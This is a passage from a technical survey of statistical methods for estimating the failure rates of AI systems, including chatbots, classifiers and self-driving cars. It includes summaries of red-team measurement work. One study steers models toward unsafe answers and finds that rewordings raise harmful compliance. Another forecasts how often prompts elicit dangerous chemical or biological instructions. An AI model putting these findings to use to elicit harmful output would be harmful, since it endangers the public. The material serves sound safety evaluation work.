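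### Adding evidence from outside the tests

The main reply to the 1993 argument is to combine test results with other evidence about the system. Ordinary Bayesian inference does this with a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement about the failure rate. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the assessor considers every prior consistent with that statement, updates them all with the test results, and reports the least favourable conclusion.

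Suppose the evidence from a system's design makes an assessor 90% sure that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000. The least favourable prior places the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the system breaks the claim but is most likely to pass the tests anyway. Write φ for the 90%, ε for 1 in 100,000 and b for 1 in 10,000. After n passes, the probability that the claim is true is at least

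φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^n]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 passes, compared with 30,000 for testing alone. The saving depends heavily on the strength of the prior evidence.

| Prior probability that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands | Passes needed to be 95% sure of less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
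| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 50% sure needs more tests than one who uses no prior evidence, because the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's statement. An assessor who is 95% sure needs no tests, because the prior already implies the conclusion.

A single failure causes another difficulty, because the statement allows a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. The least favourable prior now places the whole 90% at a failure rate of zero, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must also state how low the failure rate could plausibly be.

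Evidence that a system may never fail is especially valuable. If an assessor gives a system a 50% chance of never failing and it then passes 1,000 tests, its chance of passing another 1,000 is at least 83%, compared with 50% under a uniform prior. Its chance of surviving any number of further demands never falls below 50%. An initial 50% chance of never failing might be defensible for a small protection program that engineers have proved correct, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which accepts any text and produces partly random output.

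Littlewood and Strigini doubted that assessors could often justify strong prior beliefs even for conventional software. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, a uniform prior gives the next one a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next system still has a 1 in 7 chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. Mathematical proofs help, but they may contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, not to the real world.

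The gas supplier could more easily justify a strong prior for a simple component around the model, such as a fixed rule that transfers every conversation containing the words "smell gas" to a human. Engineers could check that rule almost completely, although it would miss customers who describe a leak in other words. Zhao accepts such containment as a supplement to testing if the assessor states what it contributes and where it stops working. Earlier versions of the assistant could also provide prior evidence if the supplier can show that the new version is no worse.

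### HIP-LLM: sets of priors for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use sets of priors in their method for language models, HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models). The method has three levels. Classes of task, such as basic Python problems, belong to broader domains, such as coding, and the domains make up the model's whole use.

Within a domain, HIP-LLM assumes that the classes' success rates cluster around a common mean μ. A second number, ν, measures how tightly they cluster and acts like a number of imaginary tests. If a model succeeds on C of N tasks in one class, the estimated success rate for given values of μ and ν is

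(C + μν)/(N + ν)

Suppose μ is 0.9 and ν is 20. A class with 6 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 0.80, well above its observed rate of 0.60, because results from the rest of the domain suggest a higher rate. A class with 600 successes in 1,000 tests gets an estimate of 0.61. Results from one domain don't affect the estimates for another.

The assessor doesn't know μ or ν, so each gets its own two-parameter prior. HIP-LLM varies these four parameters within ranges, repeats the calculation for many combinations, and reports the lowest and highest results. The operational profile then supplies the weights for averaging the figures for classes into a figure for each domain, and the domain figures into one for the whole model. HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure.

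Choosing the ranges takes care, because they can include priors that the assessor would reject. In one example, an assessor believes that a model's mean success rate in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into one parameter between 8 and 18 and another between 2 and 4, where the mean is the first divided by their sum. But these ranges also allow 8 and 4, which give a mean of 0.67.

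They tested four models on two domains with two classes each, starting every task with an empty context. The table shows the proportion of tasks each model got right.

| Domain and test set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: MBPP (basic Python) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Coding: DS-1000 (data science) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
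| Reasoning: BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Reasoning: RACE-H (school reading tests) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The researchers had no usage data, so they simulated the profiles. They first weighted the classes by the size of the test sets, then varied the mix of the two reading tests. Changing the mix from 90% BoolQ and 10% RACE-H to the reverse lowers GPT-4o's average from about 87% to 59%, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 89% to 85%. A buyer unsure of the profile would therefore take a much smaller risk with Sonnet 4.5, even though GPT-4o scores slightly higher on BoolQ.

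Newer models have superseded all four in the experiment, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking. Some of the results also conflict. The score table puts Haiku 3.5 first on RACE-H, but the paper's description of the reliability curves puts it last. The paper also gives every model an overall success rate between 80% and 87%, but GPT-4o's scores average only 68% with the stated weights.

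HIP-LLM's advantage is that it gives a range, which shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. It did not clearly improve accuracy in a simulation with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tests per class and the correct profile, HIP-LLM gave a range of 57.4% to 58.2%, while a simple model with a separate uniform prior for each class estimated 57.8%.

### Tests that are not independent

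All the calculations so far assume independent tests. Tests that tend to succeed or fail together provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Zhao lists several ways this can happen with language models, such as when conversations concern the same customer or incident, or draw on the same retrieved documents. If the gas supplier's tariff list is out of date, 50 questions about tariffs may all fail for that one reason.

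In the study by Tunctürk and colleagues, the 267 usable calls covered only nine chemical substances. GPT-5-mini passed all 90 of its runs, ten for each substance. If these were 90 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.3%. If all ten runs on a substance were bound to give the same result, there would be only nine independent tests, and the limit would be 28%.

Statisticians often use the correlation ρ between results in the same group to estimate how much information is lost. With groups of m tests, the effective number of tests is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. GPT-5-mini's 90 runs, in groups of ten, are equivalent to about 47 independent tests if the correlation is 0.1 and about 16 if it is 0.5. But the correlation can't be estimated from the results of a model that never fails, so it is safest to count substances rather than runs.

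Even nine independent tests would support a claim about other chemicals only if the chemicals tested were representative of them. The researchers chose the test chemicals ad hoc, so the 28% limit may be too low for chemicals in general.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of dependence between results by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous chat. They recalculated their estimates with success rates of 91.5%, 94% and 94.5%, using the higher rates to represent the effect of memory. The estimates shifted smoothly, but this mainly shows the effect of changing the success rate. Correlated results would also make the estimates less certain, even if the average success rate stayed the same.

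### Voting among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues wanted to know whether three models are more reliable than one. Their system gave the same page to GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B and kept each hazard statement that a majority reported. If Φ is the probability that at least two models fail, and v is the probability that the voting program itself fails, the system's failure probability is

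v + (1 − v)Φ

They used HIP-LLM to estimate each model's failure rate, combined the estimates using this formula, and set v at 0.001. The formula counts the vote as failed whenever two models fail. This is slightly pessimistic, because if the two models leave out different statements, each can still be outvoted on the statements it left out. The table gives the ranges they obtained, first with every run counted as an independent test and then with each substance counted once.

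| System | Failed runs | Failure probability, counting runs | Failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.036 | 0.004 to 0.335 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 0.082 to 0.126 | 0.119 to 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 0.339 to 0.377 | 0.327 to 0.564 |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 0.036 to 0.062 | 0.048 to 0.407 |

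These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, not sampling error. Voting was clearly better than relying on the weakest model, but not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. In the actual votes, the system failed once in 90 runs. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and Qwen then left out a statement, so the two remaining models disagreed. If the voting program failed on 5% of demands, the system would be about as unreliable as Gemini alone.

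Voting helps most when the models fail on different demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of conventional programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. If two models each fail on 10% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. But if all the failures occur among the hardest fifth of demands, where each model independently fails half the time, both fail on 5%.

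The chemical experiment cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. Gemini and Qwen never failed together, though they should have done so about three times if their failures were independent. This is only weak evidence that they have different weaknesses, because Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances with several hazard statements, and Qwen on three others. Even if those failures had fallen on substances at random, the chance of no overlap would have been 4 in 7.

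### Errors by human and model judges

Unlike the chemical study, the gas supplier has no official record to compare answers with, so it has to rely on people or another language model to judge its conversations, and both make mistakes. Zhao cites experiments in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. Model judges may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own answers.

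Let m be the share of failures that a judge misses and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly marks as failures. The failure rate in the test record is then, on average,

θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

Suppose the true rate of severe failures is 1.8%, and the judge misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. The recorded failure rate will be about 2.4%, and about two-fifths of the recorded failures will be false alarms. When failures are much rarer, false alarms outnumber real failures. In 30,000 emergency conversations, this judge would wrongly flag about 300 good ones, while an assistant failing at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce only three real failures.

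Human experts can remove most false alarms by reviewing everything the judge flags. Missed failures are harder to catch because nobody reviews them. If the judge misses 20% of failures, the supplier needs 149 clean tests instead of 119 to support the 2.5% claim, and about 37,400 instead of 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000.

This correction requires an estimate of the share of failures the judge misses, and that estimate also comes from a limited number of tests. If a judge catches all 20 failures in a trial set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the supplier would need to test the judge on 59 known failures and have it catch them all. The test failures must resemble those the assistant produces, because a judge that spots crude errors may miss plausible ones.

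The supplier could instead have experts check a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed. If they checked 300 and found no failures, this would show that fewer than 1% of the passed conversations were failures. That is useful for the billing claim, but a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 would require them to check about 30,000 and find no failures.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of failures would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same failures. Zhao warns that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and recommends having experts review a sample from each important group of demands. The analyst should then widen the limits on the failure rate to allow for the judges' errors.

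The definition of failure can also change the result. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 257 Python problems, it succeeded on 47.1% if only its first solution counted, and on 49.4% if one correct solution in three attempts was enough. Zhao therefore recommends recording the versions of the scoring rules and the judge separately from the assistant's version, so that nobody mistakes a more lenient judge for a more reliable service.

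## Testing dangerous inputs more often than they occur, and correcting for it

The failure-free runs in the previous section require testers to draw each kind of demand as often as it occurs in use. This wastes most of the tests when the danger is rare, because 119 conversations drawn from the gas supplier's profile will include about one emergency. In importance sampling, testers include emergencies more often and reweight the results.

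### How the weighting works

Write p(x) for the probability of demand x in use and q(x) for its probability in the tests. The tester draws n demands from q, runs them, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. A failing demand that is ten times as common in the tests as in use therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. On average q cancels out, and the result is the probability of failure on demand:

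Σ q(x) × F(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x)F(x)

Suppose the supplier gives 60% of its 1,000 tests to emergencies, which make up 1% of use. If the system fails on 2%, 5% and 10% of inputs in the three classes, the supplier should expect these results.

| Class | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Account | 9% | 20% | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 |
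| Emergency | 1% | 60% | 1/60 | 60 | 1 |
| All | | | | 74 | 23.5 |

The raw failure rate, 7.4%, is about three times the correct rate. Adding up the weighted failures and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 2.35%. Multiplying each weighted failure by its severity before adding and dividing gives the correct risk per demand, 1.063. Like the allocation rules that favour emergencies, this method makes the estimate of risk much more precise and the estimate of failure probability less precise.

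The ideal q draws only demands that fail, in proportion to how often they occur. Every test would then fail with a weight equal to the probability of failure on demand, so one test would be enough. But constructing this q requires already knowing that probability. In practice the tester guesses where the failures are, and how many tests the method saves depends on how good the guess is.

The calculation needs no classes, only the two probabilities for each test. But nobody can state the probability that a customer will type one particular message, so the method has worked best where testers can get p from a source such as a large collection of real inputs, a language model's own calculations or measurements of traffic.

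### Two ways it goes wrong

Suppose 0.5% of customers mention a smell of gas in passing while complaining about a bill, and the assistant always misses it. These conversations add 0.005 to the probability of failure on demand. The supplier's test generator writes mostly obvious emergencies and produces one of these conversations in every 100,000 tests, so each has a weight of 0.005/0.00001 = 500. In 1,000 tests there is a 99% chance that none appears, and the estimate is then 0.005 too low. Otherwise, usually one appears and adds 500/1,000 = 0.5, which makes the estimate far too high. The method is right on average, but every individual estimate is far off, and nearly all of them understate the risk.

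If q is zero for some demands, even the average is wrong. Suppose a tenth of emergencies are in Polish, the assistant mishandles half of those, and the generator writes only in English. The Polish emergencies contribute 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.5 to the risk per demand, and the estimate leaves this out however many tests the supplier runs. A supplier that weights whole classes, as in the table, instead wrongly assumes that the assistant handles Polish emergencies as well as English ones.

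Averaging the weights of all the tests, including the passes, is a partial check for use that the generator omits. The average should be close to 1, and if the generator omits a tenth of all use, it will be close to 0.9. But Polish emergencies are only 0.1% of use, so the check can't detect their omission.

A better protection is to draw some of the tests, say 10%, straight from the operational profile. Then q(x) is never less than a tenth of p(x), and no weight can exceed 10. In the example of the hidden gas reports, 1,000 tests would include at least one such report about 40% of the time, and each would add 0.01 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

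### Choosing which images to label

A tester who has collected a large set of images from actual use can treat it as the operational profile, with each of N images standing for 1/N of use. Finding out whether the classifier is right about each image is the expensive part. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that wants to check a tumour classifier trained abroad on its own patients, and may need a biopsy to label a single scan.

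Using a classifier's confidence to choose which images to label can give a more or a less precise accuracy estimate than random sampling does. Li and colleagues took 20% of the labels from the 80% of images on which the classifier was most confident, and the rest from the other images. For three classifiers of handwritten digits, this cut the variance of the accuracy estimate to between 20% and 38% of the variance under random sampling. They then trained classifiers on data in which two digits, such as 8 and 0, had swapped labels. These classifiers were wrong on about a fifth of the images, and the same method gave 2.9 to 3.8 times the variance of random sampling.

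The weights explain the reversal. A confident image has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a doubtful one has a weight of 0.25. A classifier trained on swapped labels is confidently wrong, so its errors fall among the images that are tested least and weighted most. If all its errors were among the confident images, the variance would be about 3.7 times that of random sampling, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. This is an awkward weakness, since a hospital tests a classifier from elsewhere because it doesn't yet trust it.

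Their own method instead picks images so that activity in the network's last hidden layer has nearly the same distribution in the sample as in the full set. This makes the sample more representative and involves no reweighting. The method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, with or without the swapped digits.

A representative sample of inputs to an accurate classifier reveals few errors for developers to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for finding more errors while still estimating the classifier's accuracy. DeepEST selects one image at a time. With probability 0.8, it favours images that the classifier labels with low confidence or that differ from the training data. Otherwise, it picks any remaining image with equal chance. It then calculates the overall probability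 of each choice and uses it to weight the result.

The DeepEST experiments used five combinations of classifier and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. For a digit classifier that was 99% accurate, random samples contained two errors on average, while DeepEST guided by confidence found 45 of the 95 errors in the whole set. For the least accurate classifier, which was 70% accurate, it found 131 errors, compared with 57 for random sampling. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data gave more precise accuracy estimates than random sampling for three of the five classifiers and less precise ones for the other two.

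*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison of eight sampling methods on 11 networks, showed the danger of a tiny q. One method sorts images into groups by suspicion score, picks a group with probability proportional to its total score, and then picks an image at random from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it picked an image that had a low suspicion score but caused an error. On one digit classifier, the median error of its estimates was similar to that of the other methods, but a few outliers made its average error by far the worst. In three cases its estimates were worse with 800 labels than with 50.

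### The same methods on models of code

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models that other developers had fine-tuned to classify program code. The tasks were spotting duplicate code, security holes and *technical debt* (shortcuts that will make a program harder to maintain). They used each of 13 methods to choose 200 tests, 30 times per model. The table gives some results for methods guided by the model's confidence. It shows the typical error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

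| Method | Duplicates: error | Duplicates: failures found | Technical debt: error | Technical debt: failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 80 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76 | 8.2 | 102 |
| Unequal draws without repeats (RHC-S) | 9.1 | 83 | 11.7 | 102 |
| Unequal draws with repeats (SUPS) | 2.6 | 44 | 3.2 | 89 |
| Groups by confidence, random draws within each (KCenterHT) | 1.9 | 42 | 2.8 | 80 |

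DeepEST found more failures than random sampling, but the errors in its estimates were more than twice as large. The method in the last row gave the best estimates but found hardly any extra failures. Its advantage on technical debt would let a tester get the same precision with about a third fewer labels, a modest but useful saving.

RHC-S had been one of the steadier methods on images, so a method's success on one kind of model is weak evidence that it will work on another. The problem may partly be that an inaccurate model's confidence is unreliable. One of the models used to detect security holes gave the correct yes-or-no answer only 46% of the time.

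These studies treat a dataset as representative of actual use. Their weights correct for how the tester chose items from the dataset, but the estimate can still be wrong if the dataset differs from the inputs the system will receive. Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code because the confidence measures used in the study apply to a single label and don't carry over directly to a long output.

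### Rare answers from language models

A language model computes a probability for each successive piece of text, or *token*, in an answer, and the product of these is the exact probability of the whole answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed request.

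They first showed why such estimates matter by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models and randomly sampling 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, choosing the likeliest token at each step, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

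To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, calculate the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activity while the model is writing. The altered model gives harmful answers far more often, so each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer with probability 1 in a million under the original and 1 in 100 under the altered model has a weight of 0.0001. Estimates from 1,000 answers by the altered model mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

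That comparison covers only requests for which the original model gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The method also produces much smaller figures, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which are too small to check by direct sampling. If the altered model seldom gives the sort of harmful answer that the original would give, the estimate will usually be too low, for the same reason as with the hidden gas reports. Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into each step, which keeps q above zero. But a 10% mixture limits the weight to 10 for each token, and these weights multiply, so a long answer can still have an enormous weight.

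The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so the gas supplier couldn't use it on a commercial model it reaches over the internet, though the model's developer could.

Even a perfect estimate for one request reveals little about similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability that Phi-4 would help someone spread xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. How often a deployed model gives such help therefore depends on which wordings people use, and importance sampling of the answers doesn't measure that.

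### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how prompts differ in *elicitation probability*, the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour. They try to predict the highest elicitation probability among many prompts from the highest few in a small sample.

The prediction relies on a regular pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. For one prompt in 10,000 it becomes 2.67, a probability of about 1 in 460, and for one in 100,000 it becomes 1.78, or about 1 in 60. To make the prediction, they take logarithms of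 the ten highest values twice, fit a straight line to the results and extend it.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

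Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning that a behaviour will appear at scale, but should be much more reluctant to treat a low forecast as proof of safety.

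The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past traffic or a small trial launch, but acknowledge that people may change their prompts in response to the model. The method extrapolates from a sample to a larger number of prompts from the same distribution, so it cannot correct for a sample drawn from a different one.

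### Turning red-team results into rates

A *red team* is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose one succeeds with 40 of 200 attacks on the gas supplier's assistant. As with debug testing, this 20% is not a failure rate in use. To correct it by importance sampling, as Zhao suggests for failure-seeking tests, the supplier would need p and q for every attack. To make the conversion possible, the red team would have to record:

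- the pool or program that its prompts came from, and the probability of selecting each one;
- every attempt, including those it abandoned, and how often it repeated each prompt;
- how often comparable messages occur in the supplier's logs.

A prompt that makes the system fail 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries, so a team that counts a prompt as successful after a single failure will report a much higher rate than the failure rate per conversation.

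Testers can adapt to earlier results and still correct for how they chose their tests, as long as they know the probability of each choice. DeepEST lets earlier choices influence later ones, but it calculates these probabilities as it goes. A person who rewrites a prompt on a hunch can't say how likely they were to choose that wording. Programs that search for the most effective attack have the same problem, and Jones and colleagues add that these programs can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice while missing others that the search was not set up to reach.

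The simplest solution is to decide before testing how to convert the test results into an estimated failure rate. If the supplier has 100,000 logged conversations, a program can score each for how likely it is to cause trouble. The red team can then draw some cases with probabilities based on the scores and the rest uniformly at random. Weighting each result by the inverse of its case's overall probability of being drawn gives an estimate of the failure rate in the logged traffic.

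The team can only roughly convert the success rate of attacks it invented into a failure rate in real use. Suppose all 200 attacks mention gas in passing, and 50 of the 100,000 logged conversations do the same. Multiplying 0.0005 by the attacks' success rate of 20% gives one failure in 10,000 conversations. This assumes that real customers' messages are as hard for the assistant as the invented ones, which the supplier can test by running the 50 real messages. If the assistant fails on only two or three, the rate is nearer 1 in 40,000.

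### Speeding up rare events in simulated driving

Developers of self-driving vehicles choose the conditions of each simulated scenario, so they can know how likely those conditions are in testing (q). They can estimate how likely the same conditions are on the road (p) from recordings of traffic. Zhao and colleagues describe importance sampling as the usual way to estimate the failure rate within one type of scenario when testers draw its details from a distribution chosen for testing.

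In an invented example, a developer simulates another car cutting in ahead of a self-driving car. In traffic, the gap is under five metres in one cut-in out of 10,000, but the simulator makes it that short in half its runs. Each crash at a short gap therefore has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 2,000 runs end in a crash, all at short gaps, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/2,000, or one in 200,000 cut-ins. If the simulator drew gaps as often as they occur in traffic, the developer would need about 10 million runs to see 50 crashes.

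The saving depends on knowing the frequency of short gaps. If it is really three in 10,000, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The result also covers only cut-ins. Zhao and colleagues note that most statistical studies of this kind cover only particular scenarios, whereas a rate for the whole vehicle requires the frequency of every type of scenario within its operational design domain.

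### Checking the simulator against the road

Weighting corrects for how often a simulator presents a situation, but not for simulated physics or sensor images that differ from reality. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a criterion for a simulator's fidelity. The tester estimates the failure rate once from real scenarios and once from simulated ones, and the simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence.

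In their illustration, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's rate must be within two percentage points of the road rate with 95% confidence. The estimates differ by only 1.15 points, but the difference has a standard error of 0.88 points. If the difference is treated as normally distributed, the probability that it lies within two points is only 0.83, so the simulator fails.

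The tester next doubles the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and finds 102 near-misses, and the probability rises to 0.91. Most of this gain comes from a chance rise in the simulated near-miss rate, from 2.25% to 2.55%. Had the rate stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would have raised the probability only to 0.85, because the 500 road scenarios would still leave a standard error of 0.81 points. In the illustration, the tester then improves the simulator, gets 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, and just passes.

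Once the simulator is approved, the tester runs 50,000 scenarios in it and obtains a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulator, which matches the road to within two percentage points, so the road rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval, from 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that a claim about the vehicle also needs other evidence for the simulator, such as the quality of its physical models. They leave the method for combining the two kinds of evidence to future work.

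The criterion is weakest for the rare events that importance sampling is meant to measure. If crashes happen once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include none. A simulator in which the car can never crash would then match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn that small samples will normally mislead in this way, and suggest a criterion should treat hazards missing from the simulator as worse than simulated failures that never happen on the road.

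A simulator can also match the overall near-miss rate on the road while producing too many near-misses at junctions and too few at short gaps. Importance sampling would then concentrate the runs on short gaps, where the simulator underestimates the risk, and the weighted crash rate would be too low. A developer who plans to oversample short gaps therefore needs to compare the simulator with real or test-track data on short gaps in particular.

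The gas supplier faces the same question if it uses a language model to play its customers. Angell and colleagues propose simulating users this way to extend their method to whole conversations. The supplier could compare failure rates in real and simulated conversations, but it would need to compare emergencies separately. Only about five in 500 real conversations are emergencies.

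## Testing to find and repair failures

The methods so far measure the gas supplier's assistant without changing it. If the supplier also repairs the failures it finds, it needs to know which tests will leave the assistant failing least often. Frankl and colleagues built a mathematical model to answer this question. Earlier researchers had mostly compared sets of tests by whether they would find at least one failure, however unimportant.

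### Failure regions and repairs

Frankl and colleagues avoid the word "fault", although programmers commonly use it, because a program has no definite number of faults. People identify a fault by the change that cured a failure, but many different changes can cure the same failure, so two teams repairing the same program might change different lines. One change might also cure two failures that seemed unrelated.

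They therefore define a repair by its effects. A change fixes a set of failing inputs if all of them now succeed and no input that used to succeed now fails. A failure region is a set of inputs that some change fixes exactly.

For simplicity, the model assumes that failure regions don't overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that any test that hits a region leads to a repair that removes all of it. It also assumes that every tester makes the same repair, however they found the failure. Frankl and colleagues consider this last assumption unrealistic, especially for highly reliable programs, where failures may depend on rare and complicated patterns of behaviour.

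### A single failure region

Suppose a system has one failure region, which makes up a share q of demands in use. The supplier runs t *operational tests*, meaning tests drawn from the operational profile. They all miss the region with probability (1 − q)^t, which leaves the probability of failure at q. Otherwise the supplier repairs the region and the probability of failure falls to zero. The expected probability of failure after testing is therefore

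q(1 − q)^t

Now suppose the supplier runs debug tests instead, with tᵢ tests in class i. Each test in that class has a probability dᵢ, its *detection rate*, of hitting the region. The expected probability of failure is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the detection rate is the same in every class, debug testing is better when d is greater than q. If the tests differ in cost, the supplier should compare the detection rate per pound. A debug test that costs four times as much as an operational test has to be about four times as likely to hit the region to match it per pound.

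In this model, operational testing limits the expected failure rate left by any one region. With 1,000 tests, q(1 − q)^t is at most about 0.00037 whatever the region's size, because larger regions are easier to hit and smaller ones cause fewer failures. Debug testing has no such limit, so if its tests never hit a region that causes failures in 10% of use, the whole 10% remains. However, the limit for operational testing is weak when failures are severe. With a severity of 1,000, a region could still add up to 0.37 to the expected risk per demand.

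### Driven miles and chosen scenarios

Zhao and colleagues apply these formulas to self-driving vehicles. They treat driving as a series of scenarios, and testing by mileage as a form of operational testing, because each scenario arises as often in the tests as it does in use. In scenario testing, the developer instead divides the tests among types of scenario, such as cut-ins and left turns.

In one of their cases, the failure region lies entirely within one type of scenario. The developer gives every type the same number of tests and draws scenarios within each type as they occur in use. Scenario testing is then better if the failing type is much rarer in use than its share of the tests, and driving is better if the type is much more common. (The paper's closing sentence on this case reverses the second result, but its inequality supports the version given here.)

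Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests and gives 50 to each of 20 types of scenario. The vehicle fails in 5 of every 10,000 scenarios, all of one type. The table shows the expected failures per 10,000 scenarios after testing and repair.

| Failing type's share of use | Failure rate within that type | After 1,000 driven scenarios | After 50 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.03 |
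| 5% | 1% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Driving gives the same result in every row because the chance of meeting the failure on the road is the same. Scenario testing does far better in the first row because 50 tests of a rare type in which the vehicle fails one time in ten will almost certainly reveal the problem. In the last row, 950 of the 1,000 scenario tests cover types in which the vehicle never fails.

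Scenario testing can also do much worse than driving. If the common type in the last row failed 1% of the time, the vehicle would start with 50 failures per 10,000 scenarios. Driving would reduce the expected number to 0.3, but scenario testing only to 30.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a failure that can happen in any type of scenario, such as an error in recognising objects. The benefit of testing then depends on how often the test scenarios include the conditions that trigger the failure. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 5 of every 10,000 scenarios on the road. If the scenario generator produces these conditions four times as often, 1,000 tests reduce the expected failures to about 0.7 per 10,000. If it produces them only a fifth as often, the figure is about 4.5.

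The developer doesn't yet know where the failures are, so it can't choose between the methods by looking up the right row. But it can use what it knows about how often each type occurs. Scenario tests are most useful for rare, dangerous types, while driving is a good check on common types that the developer wrongly assumed to be safe.

### Many failure regions

With several regions, the expected probability of failure is the sum of what remains of each. If region j causes failures in a share qⱼ of use and each debug test hits it with probability dⱼ, the expected totals after t tests are

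operational testing: Σ qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)^t

debug testing: Σ qⱼ(1 − dⱼ)^t

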